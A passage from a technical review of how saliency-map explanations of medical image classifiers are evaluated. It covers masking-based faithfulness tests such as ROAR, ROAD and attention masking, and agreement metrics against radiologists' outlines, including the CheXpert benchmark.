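Removing regions instead of individual pixels can change which method scores best. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a method may score well on deletion by finding the few pixels that most affect the network's output, without finding the most important regions. That study used about 100 segments per image. On a scan of 224 × 224 pixels, each segment would cover about 500 pixels, twenty times the area of a calcification five pixels wide. Region removal therefore suits large findings such as pneumonia better than fine ones. It also takes little computation,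 since 100 segments need only 100 runs of the classifier per scan.

### The replacement value

No test can simply take a pixel away, because a convolutional network needs a number in every position. The choice of number can decide which map wins. In the model $f = 3a + b$ from the previous section, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the plain gradient ranked $a$ first and Integrated Gradients from zero ranked $b$ first. The size of the change in the output depends on the value that replaces each input:

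| Replacement value | Change from replacing $a$ | Change from replacing $b$ | More important input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 2 | $b$ |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | $a$ |

Replacing the masked pixels with zeros confirms the ranking given by Integrated Gradients, but replacing them with ones confirms the ranking given by the plain gradient, even though the model, input and maps are the same.

The direction of the change matters too. Replacing $a$ with 1 raises the output from 2.3 to 5, while replacing $b$ with 1 lowers it to 1.3. The deletion score improves when the output falls, so removing $b$ first would still give the better score.

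Apart from their signs, the numbers in the table match the Integrated Gradients values for references of 0 and 1. For a model that only adds up its inputs, replacing one input with the reference value changes the output by exactly the amount that Integrated Gradients attributes to that input. Real classifiers are not this simple, but a test that masks with black still shares an assumption with Integrated Gradients from a black reference, so it may favour that method.

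The value that replaces a masked pixel can also have a medical meaning in a scan. Blacking out healthy lung on a chest X-ray might imitate a collapsed lung, adding evidence of disease instead of removing evidence of health. White patches could resemble fluid or inflammation. Brocki and colleagues tried to avoid such effects by using black masks on scans taken with a contrast agent and white masks on scans taken without one, which erased the brightness that separates the two labels. This method works only when researchers know which brightness is evidence for which label.

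### Unfamiliar images

The main objection to perturbation tests is that a half-masked scan is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. Its output may drop because the image is strange, even if the masked pixels were irrelevant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network correctly labelled 76.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on photographs altered in this way, it reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the altered photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

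They also built a small artificial dataset in which only four of 16 inputs carried any information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy soon dropped without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started removing the useful ones.

#### Retraining

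Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should perform badly.

The results were unkind to the popular methods. On Food 101, a set of photographs of dishes, the network reached 84.5% on intact images. After the removal of the top 90% of pixels, retrained networks reached these accuracies:

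| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% |
| Random | 68.4% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% |

Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Squared SmoothGrad, which differs only by a squaring step, identified nearly all the information the new networks needed.

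Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings on three datasets at five levels of masking, once removing the top pixels and once keeping them. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limited its ROAR experiment to the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

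ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that needs explaining, which is a more serious problem for medical use. *GANMEX* (2020) says the result indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model. Suppose a COVID-19 classifier relies on a printed letter "R", and a faithful map ranks the letter first. After researchers erase the letter from every training image, a new classifier can learn from the lungs instead. Its accuracy hardly drops, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundant information can hide the effect of removing pixels, but argued that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels informed the original model. They also argued that testing several levels of masking should reveal when the last redundant copy disappears. Their argument is reasonable for redundant pixels, but it doesn't help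 when the shortcut is small and the alternative evidence is spread throughout the lungs.

#### Filling in the gaps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another flaw in retraining. The shape of the masked area can reveal the label even after the pixels inside it are removed. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, masking the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a gap on the object's side, and a retrained network can use the gap's position to classify the image. A mass-shaped gap in a mammogram would reveal the label in the same way.

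They express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $x'$ be the masked image, $C$ the label, and $M$ the pattern of masked positions:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only $I(x'; C \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels, but the left side also includes $I(M; C)$, the information in the shape of the masked region. If the masked pixels have a conspicuous constant value, the pattern $M$ can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset $I(M; C)$.

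Their remedy, ROAD, makes the masked pixels hard to detect. It estimates each one from its neighbours and adds a little noise, a technique they call noisy linear imputation. With this filling, retraining made little difference to the results, so they dropped it and cut computing time by up to 99%. ROAD can therefore test the original classifier, which makes it more useful to a hospital than ROAR.

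When the software fills in a mask that covers only part of a tumour, it restores some of the tumour from the surrounding tumour pixels. It fills a large gap with a smooth patch that may still look unusual. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD scores. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* smoothed the maps from its own method, and their ROAR results improved to the level of Grad-CAM's. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the classifier, so Grad-CAM's good scores may come partly from its coarse grid.

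#### Training with masked images

Brocki and Chung trained the classifier once, on a mixture of intact and randomly masked images, and used it both to produce the saliency maps and to test them. In half of the training batches for Food 101, they set as many as 30% of individual pixels to zero and added squares of zeros up to 10 pixels wide. The classifier learned to treat zeros as missing information.

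This changed which method scored highest. The table shows fidelity on the paper's scale, where a random ranking scores 0. Signed maps rank negative values lowest, and for the two gradient methods they are also multiplied by the image.

| Map | Ordinary training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Plain gradient, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
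| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |

The signs of the saliency values account for most of the gain. In the ordinary network, masking pixels with strongly negative values lowered the class score immediately. In the network trained with masked images, masking such pixels first raised the score, as it should if they counted against the label. Brocki and Chung conclude that the rapid changes of sign in these maps, which other researchers had attributed to error, may describe the network correctly.

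Their results contradict ROAR's on the same set of photographs. Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking in ROAR but far better than one in their test. Brocki and Chung suspect that ROAR measures how much information is left for a new network to learn from, rather than how much the original network relied on. This explanation is also consistent with the effect of the signs, because a signed ranking removes the strongly negative pixels last, so a retrained network can still learn from them.

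This approach reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food 101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. It also protects only against random masking of the kind used in training. Like ROAR, it can't assess a classifier that a hospital already uses, so it makes more sense for developers who can plan the test before they train the model. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) take this idea further in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* by training the classifier together with a second network that selects what to mask. They fill the masked areas with noise that has the same average and spread as the image, so that the altered images look less foreign.

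#### Attention masking

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, can leave out part of a scan. They cut the image into square patches and repeatedly update the description of each patch with information from the others, using weights called attention to control how much each patch contributes. Attention masking suppresses the contribution of selected patches, so the software doesn't have to fill them in with an artificial brightness or retrain the network.

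Convolutional networks have no equivalent step, so the technique can't be used on many medical classifiers. The technique also removes whole patches, so it can't test the ranking of pixels within a patch. A transformer trained only on complete scans may still behave oddly when half of the patches are missing.

### Four ways of masking a breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three replacement values in September 2026. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 samples, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116. The transformer processes each volume as a series of slices and combines them into one prediction.

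The researchers tested seven saliency methods. Two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the grid. Last-layer Attention shows the attention weights of the final layer, and Attention Rollout combines the weights of all layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The researchers removed 5% of the patches at a time, calculated deletion scores, and averaged them so that each of the three labels counted equally.

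Before training, they rescaled the brightness of the scans to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their "black" was −10 and their "white" was 10, both outside the range of any test scan. The third replacement value was the lowest brightness in the scan itself. The table covers the five methods that produce a separate map for each label, and lower scores are better.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
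|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. With attention masking, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. Grad-CAM's score barely changed between the two tests. The random ranking's score changed because black patches badly degraded the prediction wherever they were placed. The black-masking test alone would therefore have suggested that none of the maps contained much information about the network.

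Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled choice. But replacing pixels with the darkest value in the scan separated the best methods from the random ranking almost as well, probably because every scan contains some pixels of that brightness. Developers can also use this value with convolutional networks.

The replacement strategies changed the methods' distance from the random ranking more than their order. Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.001 with black masking, and Grad-CAM led by 0.004 with the darkest value and by 0.010 with white. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case, so these changes of leader could be due to chance. The published figures are also inconsistent for GMAR, whose deletion score with attention masking is 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another.

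A doctor usually looks at the brightest part of a map, so Poolpol and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve for just the first 30% of the masking. Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM there, with a lower area of 0.110 against 0.117, although the two had tied to three decimals over the whole curve. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. These intervals overlap as well, so the safest reading is that both methods beat the other three on this network and that the test can't separate the two.

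Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce one map per scan, regardless of the label. For a fair comparison, the researchers averaged the other methods' maps over the three labels. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of the random ranking, while Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from having a separate map for each label.

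The network labelled only 57% of the test samples correctly and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, since a map should reflect the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is good. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the ranking of methods would hold for other networks. A stronger network might concentrate on lesions instead of the scattered cues this one used, and a different method might then reflect its reasoning best. Poolpol and colleagues leave that question open.

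### What a good score establishes

A deletion curve can be steep because the map is good or because the network is fragile. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, applied seven faithfulness scores to classifiers that identify an embryo's stage of development from microscope images. One of their networks, BR-NPA, produces its own map as part of each prediction. When they dimmed the highlighted areas, the network lost 89% of its confidence on average, the best result of the nine approaches compared. But when they dimmed everything except the highlighted areas, it lost 91%, the worst result. The simplest explanation is that this network loses confidence on any dimmed image. If so, its score on the deletion test is poor evidence that the map found the right places.

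Differences between networks don't explain all of the disagreement. Gomez and colleagues also compared five maps of the same convolutional network, and Ablation-CAM had the best deletion score while RISE had the best insertion score. Across all nine approaches, some pairs of faithfulness scores produced nearly opposite rankings. Tests that hide the highlighted areas tended to agree with each other, as did tests that reveal them.

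A flat curve is also hard to interpret. If a mammogram shows two cancers and either is enough for a malignant prediction, masking one leaves the output unchanged. The curve for a map that correctly ranks both cancers at the top then starts flat, just like the curve for a map that marks healthy tissue, and the two differ only once the second cancer is masked.

A good score therefore supports a claim only about the intervention used, and researchers should state which one they used. In the breast MRI network, suppressing the patches Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the network's confidence faster than suppressing random patches, which establishes that the output depended on those patches under that intervention. Masking the same patches in black gave no clear sign of this dependence.

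## Measuring agreement with an expert mask

Plausibility scores measure how well the high values in a saliency map coincide with the expert mask, the area a doctor has outlined. Unlike perturbation tests, they require a doctor but don't require the classifier once the map exists. Some scores use the value of every pixel. Others first reduce the map to a marked region using a cut-off, which can affect the result as much as the saliency method does.

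In the formulas below, $S_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$ and $G$ is the set of pixels in the expert mask.

### Scoring every pixel

ROC AUC treats the map as a classifier of pixels, whose task is to separate the mask from the background. It is the probability that a random pixel inside the mask has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{ROC AUC} = P(S_i > S_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_i = S_j), \qquad i \in G,\; j \notin G$$

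The name refers to the ROC curve, which plots the share of mask pixels above each possible cut-off against the share of background pixels above it. The area under that curve equals the probability in the formula. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

AUPRC is the area under a different curve, which plots precision against recall. If $S_t$ is the set of pixels with a value of at least $t$, then

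$$\text{precision}(t) = \frac{|S_t \cap G|}{|S_t|}, \qquad \text{recall}(t) = \frac{|S_t \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map highlights. Neither counts the background that the map correctly leaves dark. A random map's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is about equal to the share of the image that the mask covers, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor for a lesion that fills a third of the scan but good for one that fills a hundredth.

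Relevance mass uses the values themselves instead of their order:

$$\text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} S_i}{\sum_{i} S_i}$$

In a signed map, positive and negative values can cancel out in the denominator of relevance mass, so researchers have to take absolute values or drop the negative ones first. Relevance mass also depends on the size of the lesion, because a uniform map gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

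Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for region size by dividing the share of a map's positive values inside a region by the share of the image that the region covers. A uniform map then scores 1. They applied this to the whole chest, outlined by software on each X-ray, rather than to lesions. For the findings that a convolutional network reported, the median Grad-CAM map scored between 1.55 and 1.67. For a vision transformer, the medians were between 0.98 and 1.21, so its maps were hardly more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map. The highest possible score depends on the region's size. If the chest fills half the image, no map can score above 2.

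### Scoring a marked region

Let $M$ be the set of pixels that the map marks after someone has chosen a cut-off. Dice and IoU (short for "intersection over union") both measure how far $M$ and $G$ overlap:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|M \cap G|}{|M| + |G|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|} = \frac{\text{Dice}}{2 - \text{Dice}}$$

Some papers report an F1 score, which for pixels is the same as Dice. On a single scan, Dice and IoU always rank two maps in the same order, although IoU is lower unless both are 0 or 1. Averages over several scans can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method matches the lesion perfectly in one scan and misses it completely in a second, while another method reaches an IoU of 0.45 on both scans. The first method has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average Dice (0.62 against 0.50).

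The hit rate ignores everything but the map's peak. For $N$ scans it is

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n$$

where $h_n$ is 1 if the highest-scoring pixel of map $n$ lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. It needs no cut-off and doesn't penalise a map for covering only part of a lesion. Large findings are easier to hit by luck, since a random pixel lands inside the mask with a probability equal to the mask's share of the image.

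### Two maps of one lesion

Suppose a lesion covers 360 of a scan's 10,000 pixels. Map A marks 324 of the lesion's pixels and 482 pixels outside it. Map B marks 252 of the lesion's pixels and 40 outside it. In both maps, marked pixels have a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lesion marked | 90% | 70% |
| Share of the background marked | 5% | 0.4% |
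| ROC AUC | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Relevance mass | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Dice | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| IoU | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Map A scores higher than map B on ROC AUC but lower on every other measure. For maps with only two values, ROC AUC is the average of the share of the lesion marked and the share of the background left unmarked, which gives (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 for A and (0.70 + 0.996) / 2 for B. The two shares count equally, but one percent of the lesion is about 4 pixels and one percent of the background is about 96. Marking one more lesion pixel therefore offsets marking 27 background pixels by mistake. Dice and IoU penalize those 27 pixels much more heavily.

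This is why ROC AUC can be high even for an imprecise map when the lesion is small. A map that marks the whole lesion and a fifth of the background has an ROC AUC of 0.90, although the marked region is more than six times as large as the lesion and the Dice score is only 0.27. If the lesion filled half the scan, a map that marked the same fractions of lesion and background would have the same ROC AUC but a Dice score of 0.91. ROC AUC also depends on how the scan is cropped. Adding a black border that doubles the scan's width and height raises map A's ROC AUC from 0.925 to 0.944 if A leaves the border unmarked, but doesn't change its Dice score.

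ROC AUC can be useful for comparing these maps. A doctor who wants to be sure of looking in the right area might well prefer map A, which misses only a tenth of the lesion. But an ROC AUC of 0.93 doesn't mean that the highlighted area is mostly lesion, and in map A 60% of that area lies outside the lesion.

### Choosing the cut-off

Real maps have many values between the lowest and the highest, so Dice and IoU depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses. The simplest rule rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and marks every pixel above a fixed value such as 0.5. A single extreme pixel can then push the rest of the map below the cut-off, which is a risk with grainy methods such as Integrated Gradients.

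Marking a fixed percentage of pixels avoids this and gives every map the same area, but lesions vary in area. On the 10,000-pixel scan, the top 5% is 500 pixels, so even a map that ranks all 360 lesion pixels first can't exceed an IoU of 360/500, or 0.72. For a 50-pixel lesion, the maximum would be 0.10. In general, IoU cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger.

Otsu's method derives the cut-off from the map itself. It tries every value $t$ and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a low group and a high group:

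$$\sigma^2(t) = w_0(t)\, w_1(t)\, \left[\mu_0(t) - \mu_1(t)\right]^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values, and the method picks the $t$ that gives the largest result. Suppose a map has six pixels at 0, two at 0.4 and two at 1. A cut between 0 and 0.4 gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.118, and a cut between 0.4 and 1 gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.130, so the method marks only the two brightest pixels. The method needs no expert masks, but it splits any map that isn't flat, so it will also mark a region on a healthy scan.

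Researchers who have spare scans with masks can instead try a range of cut-offs on them and keep the one with the highest IoU. The result then depends partly on the tuning, as *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on a vision transformer for chest X-rays, shows. With the network's weights frozen, refitting only the step that turns maps into boxes improved the scores at the strictest threshold on images from two other collections. The paper recommends fitting this step on validation images, freezing it before the test, and reporting results for several levels of required overlap. Readers seem to need at least this much to compare two published scores.

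A cut-off can also change which network scores highest. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three convolutional networks to recognise drowning on post-mortem CT scans, using a sample of 153 people who had drowned and 160 who had died of other causes. They made saliency maps with Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, and compared them with areas that four radiological technologists had marked on 150 images. They scored the whole highlighted area first and then only the part above Otsu's cut-off. The table gives the median scores.

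| Network | IoU, whole area | IoU, after Otsu | Precision, whole area → after Otsu | Recall, whole area → after Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.66 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.36 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 1.00 → 0.63 |

AlexNet has the highest IoU when the whole highlighted area is counted, but VGG16 overtakes it after thresholding. AlexNet's brightest areas are mostly inside the marked findings but cover only a fifth of them, so a stricter cut-off raises its precision but sharply lowers its IoU. Zeng and colleagues report that the whole maps were about three to four times as large as the annotations, which limits IoU to around 0.35 even with perfect placement. These figures must be averages over the networks, since AlexNet's median IoU was 0.48.

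The saliency maps of the networks that classified best agreed least with the expert annotations. Of the three networks, AlexNet had the lowest classification AUC, at 0.94, and Inception-ResNet-V2 the highest, at 0.98. The researchers suspect that the larger networks overfitted the small dataset. But the map for Inception-ResNet-V2 covered all of the annotations and much more, so its low IoU may reflect the coarseness of the map more than a network that used the wrong parts of the image.

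### XRAI

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) developed a saliency method that produces regions directly. It first scores each pixel using Integrated Gradients with a black and a white reference. A standard algorithm also divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. Because the segments depend on the algorithm's settings, the method runs it six times, from fine to coarse, and pools the results. It then discards segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels so that they include their edges.

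The software then builds up a region $R$, which is empty at first. For each remaining segment $s$ it computes the average score $A_i$ of the pixels that $R$ doesn't yet contain:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus R|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus R} A_i$$

The method adds the segment with the highest average score per pixel to $R$ and repeats the calculation until $R$ covers the whole image or no segments are left. Segments rank in the order they are added. A segment of 100 pixels with a total score of 5 would be added before one of 400 pixels with a total of 8, because its average is 0.05 rather than 0.02. Positive and negative scores within a segment cancel out, which removes much of the graininess.

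On photographs with outlined objects, XRAI had a pixel AUC of 0.836 and an F1 score of 0.786, compared with 0.729 and 0.681 for Integrated Gradients with the same two references, and 0.742 and 0.715 for Grad-CAM. XRAI uses the same pixel scores as Integrated Gradients, so its gain over that method comes from grouping them along the visible edges in the image. The segmentation algorithm finds those edges without using the classifier, so a better match with the mask doesn't prove that XRAI describes the classifier better.

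Some separate evidence suggests that it does. Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a variant of the insertion test, sharpening blurred photographs area by area. With a ResNet-50 network, XRAI scored 0.749, Grad-CAM 0.760, and Integrated Gradients 0.575. Because the test ranked the methods similarly to expert masks, they suggest that it can replace the masks where none exist. This is plausible for photographs of dogs and balloons, where the classifier probably uses the pictured object, but the substitution would fail for a scan where the classifier uses a printed letter. They also plotted confidence against the image's compressed file size instead of the sharpened area, arguing that an area scale unduly penalises connected regions. This choice helps XRAI and Grad-CAM.

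The segments suit some medical findings better than others. Widening a segment by 5 pixels on each side turns a calcification 5 pixels wide into a patch 15 pixels wide, with nine times the area. Even with perfect segmentation, the patch's IoU with the expert mask could not exceed 0.11.

### The CheXpert benchmark

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) report the most thorough test of saliency maps against radiologists' outlines. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, without using any outlines. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

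Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten findings on the test images: airspace opacity, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces), edema, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), lung lesion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung), and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two was the human benchmark for the saliency maps.

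The researchers tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation and Occlusion. They ran the first three on three networks and the other four only on DenseNet121, a common convolutional network. To make the predictions and maps more stable, they averaged them over several trained versions of each network. They set cut-offs with Otsu's method. Repeating the analysis with tuned cut-offs did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists.

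The pixel-level methods needed extra processing before the IoU calculation. Saporta and colleagues smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps from DenseNet121 by averaging over windows 100 pixels wide, a width they tuned on the validation images. The benchmark's IoU for Integrated Gradients therefore applies to a blurred version of the map that few doctors would ever see.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but still worse than the radiologists. In relative terms, its IoU averaged over the ten findings was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its average hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1% to 35.5%). Its IoU was significantly lower for five findings, and its hit rate for seven. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where IoU was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower.

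Grad-CAM beat the human benchmark on IoU for atelectasis and consolidation, by 128.1% for consolidation. But radiologists often disagreed about where the consolidation was. The points they chose fell inside the reference outlines for only 51% of consolidations, although they knew that the finding was present. Beating the human benchmark therefore does not necessarily show that Grad-CAM located the consolidation.

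Classification and localization can diverge widely, as they did for support devices. The classifier's AUROC for devices was 0.969, so it gave a higher score to an X-ray with a device than to one without in about 97% of pairs. Yet Grad-CAM's IoU for devices was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355. Tubes and wires are long and thin, and the radiologists had to trace all of them. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell was far wider than a tube. A classifier may also need only a short piece of a tube to detect it.

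Size and shape mattered for the other findings too. The researchers fitted regressions to the X-rays that had both a map region and a reference outline, rescaling each feature from 0 to 1 within each finding. The fitted IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest to the largest examples and fell by 0.425 from the most compact to the most elongated. It also fell by 0.256 with irregularity, measured as the fraction of the smallest enclosing rectangle that the finding didn't fill. The number of separate areas had no significant effect, although Grad-CAM often merged several areas into one. Smaller size, elongation and irregularity also widened the gap in IoU between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, so findings with these features weren't just harder for everyone.

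Maps agreed better with the outlines when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the procedure, because for that analysis the software deleted the marked region whenever the predicted probability was low, which set the IoU to zero. Among X-rays with the finding, the hit rate rose with confidence for four of the ten findings.

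Saporta and colleagues stress that these results don't reveal whether the classifier or the saliency method was at fault. They call an unfaithful map of a sound classifier the nightmare scenario, because a hospital might reject a classifier that works. They conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model relies on, which is a stronger claim than the data justify. The maps did agree poorly with radiologists on small and complex findings, but determining how much the classifier and the saliency method each contributed requires a test of faithfulness on the same classifier, which the benchmark didn't include.

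### What later benchmarks found

The researchers released part of their outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset, which others have built on. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) trained a newer convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-S, on CheXpert. With this network, Grad-CAM's average hit rate was 0.376, compared with 0.814 for the radiologists. A hit rate 29.4% below 0.814, as in the original benchmark, would be about 0.57. Both studies used the same saliency method and covered the same findings, so most of the difference probably comes from the network and from averaging over several versions of it.

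The classifier MedicalPatchNet divides the X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. Its map shows the patch scores, so by construction it gives each patch's contribution to the prediction. The map had a hit rate of 0.485, and the classifier performed about as well as EfficientNetV2-S on the ten findings. For support devices, the map's hit rate was 0.668, against 0.272 for Grad-CAM. The map is as faithful as possible at the level of patches but still fell far short of the radiologists, so a large gap can exist without any fault in the map. The gap may then come from what the classifier used or from the size of the patches.

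The IoU results from the same experiment depend on which X-rays are included. Wienholt and colleagues tuned one cut-off for each finding, then calculated IoU twice. The first calculation included only X-rays that had both an outline and a region marked by the map. The second also included X-rays where the map marked a region but the finding was absent, and X-rays where the finding was present but the map marked nothing.

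| Map | IoU, outline and marked region both present | IoU, including false and missing regions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.049 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled by the prediction | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| MedicalPatchNet, raw patch scores | 0.164 | 0.056 |

The order of the two families reverses. Every false or missing region has an IoU of zero, so maps that stay empty when there is nothing to find score higher in the second column. Staying empty in those cases is useful to a doctor, but the scores also depend on the classifier's accuracy, particularly for the version of MedicalPatchNet that multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability.

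Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with radiologists for 520 outlined findings on CheXpert X-rays, using networks trained at a different hospital. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for the radiologists. The radiologists' rate is higher than the earlier 0.814 because the selection of findings differs. Hit rates also varied widely between findings. With DenseNet-121, the map's peak fell on the enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the training hospital and on thickened pleura (the lining of the lung) in 5% of cases at a site in Vietnam.

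Restricting the analysis to findings that the classifier had reported raised DenseNet-121's hit rate on CheXpert from 0.541 to 0.687, as one would expect if correct detections are based on the lesion, but lowered the transformer's from 0.368 to 0.151. The researchers consider Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer because its maps correlated poorly with those of two other saliency methods, which agreed with each other.

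The choice of findings can also change the headline number. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which compares language models that accept images with the same radiologists and Grad-CAM baseline, excludes support devices because they aren't a disease. Excluding them would shrink the original gap in hit rate from 29% to about 25%.

Grad-CAM isn't always the best of the common methods by these measures. On lung nodules and pancreatic tumours, Zhang and colleagues found low scores for all of them:

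| ResNet-18 network | Nodules: IoU | Nodules: hit rate | Tumours: IoU | Tumours: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.211 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.091 | 0.139 |
| Occlusion | 0.150 | 0.290 | 0.111 | 0.239 |
| RISE | 0.126 | 0.271 | 0.115 | 0.245 |

The paper's text describes Grad-CAM as performing better on these medical images, but its table shows Grad-CAM with the lowest IoU of all six methods on both datasets. Integrated Gradients has a higher IoU than Grad-CAM but a lower hit rate, so two measures of agreement with the same masks can give different rankings of plausibility.

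Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations between their scores. For ResNet-18, the correlation between IoU and hit rate ranged from 0.09 to 0.85, depending on the saliency method. The correlation between IoU and the insertion score, their measure of faithfulness, ranged from 0.26 to 0.72. All of these are positive, so plausibility and faithfulness tended to rise together in these experiments, but at the lower end of the range one predicts the other poorly.

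### Whose mask, and how much of the lesion

All of these scores treat the expert mask as correct, but experts draw different masks for the same image. The four annotators in the drowning study followed written rules, consulted the autopsy and radiology reports, and revised their work after comments from a more experienced colleague. One of them still marked significantly smaller areas than the other three. Zeng and colleagues kept the four sets of masks separate, and AlexNet's median IoU for the whole highlighted area was 0.42 with that annotator's masks and between 0.49 and 0.52 with the others.

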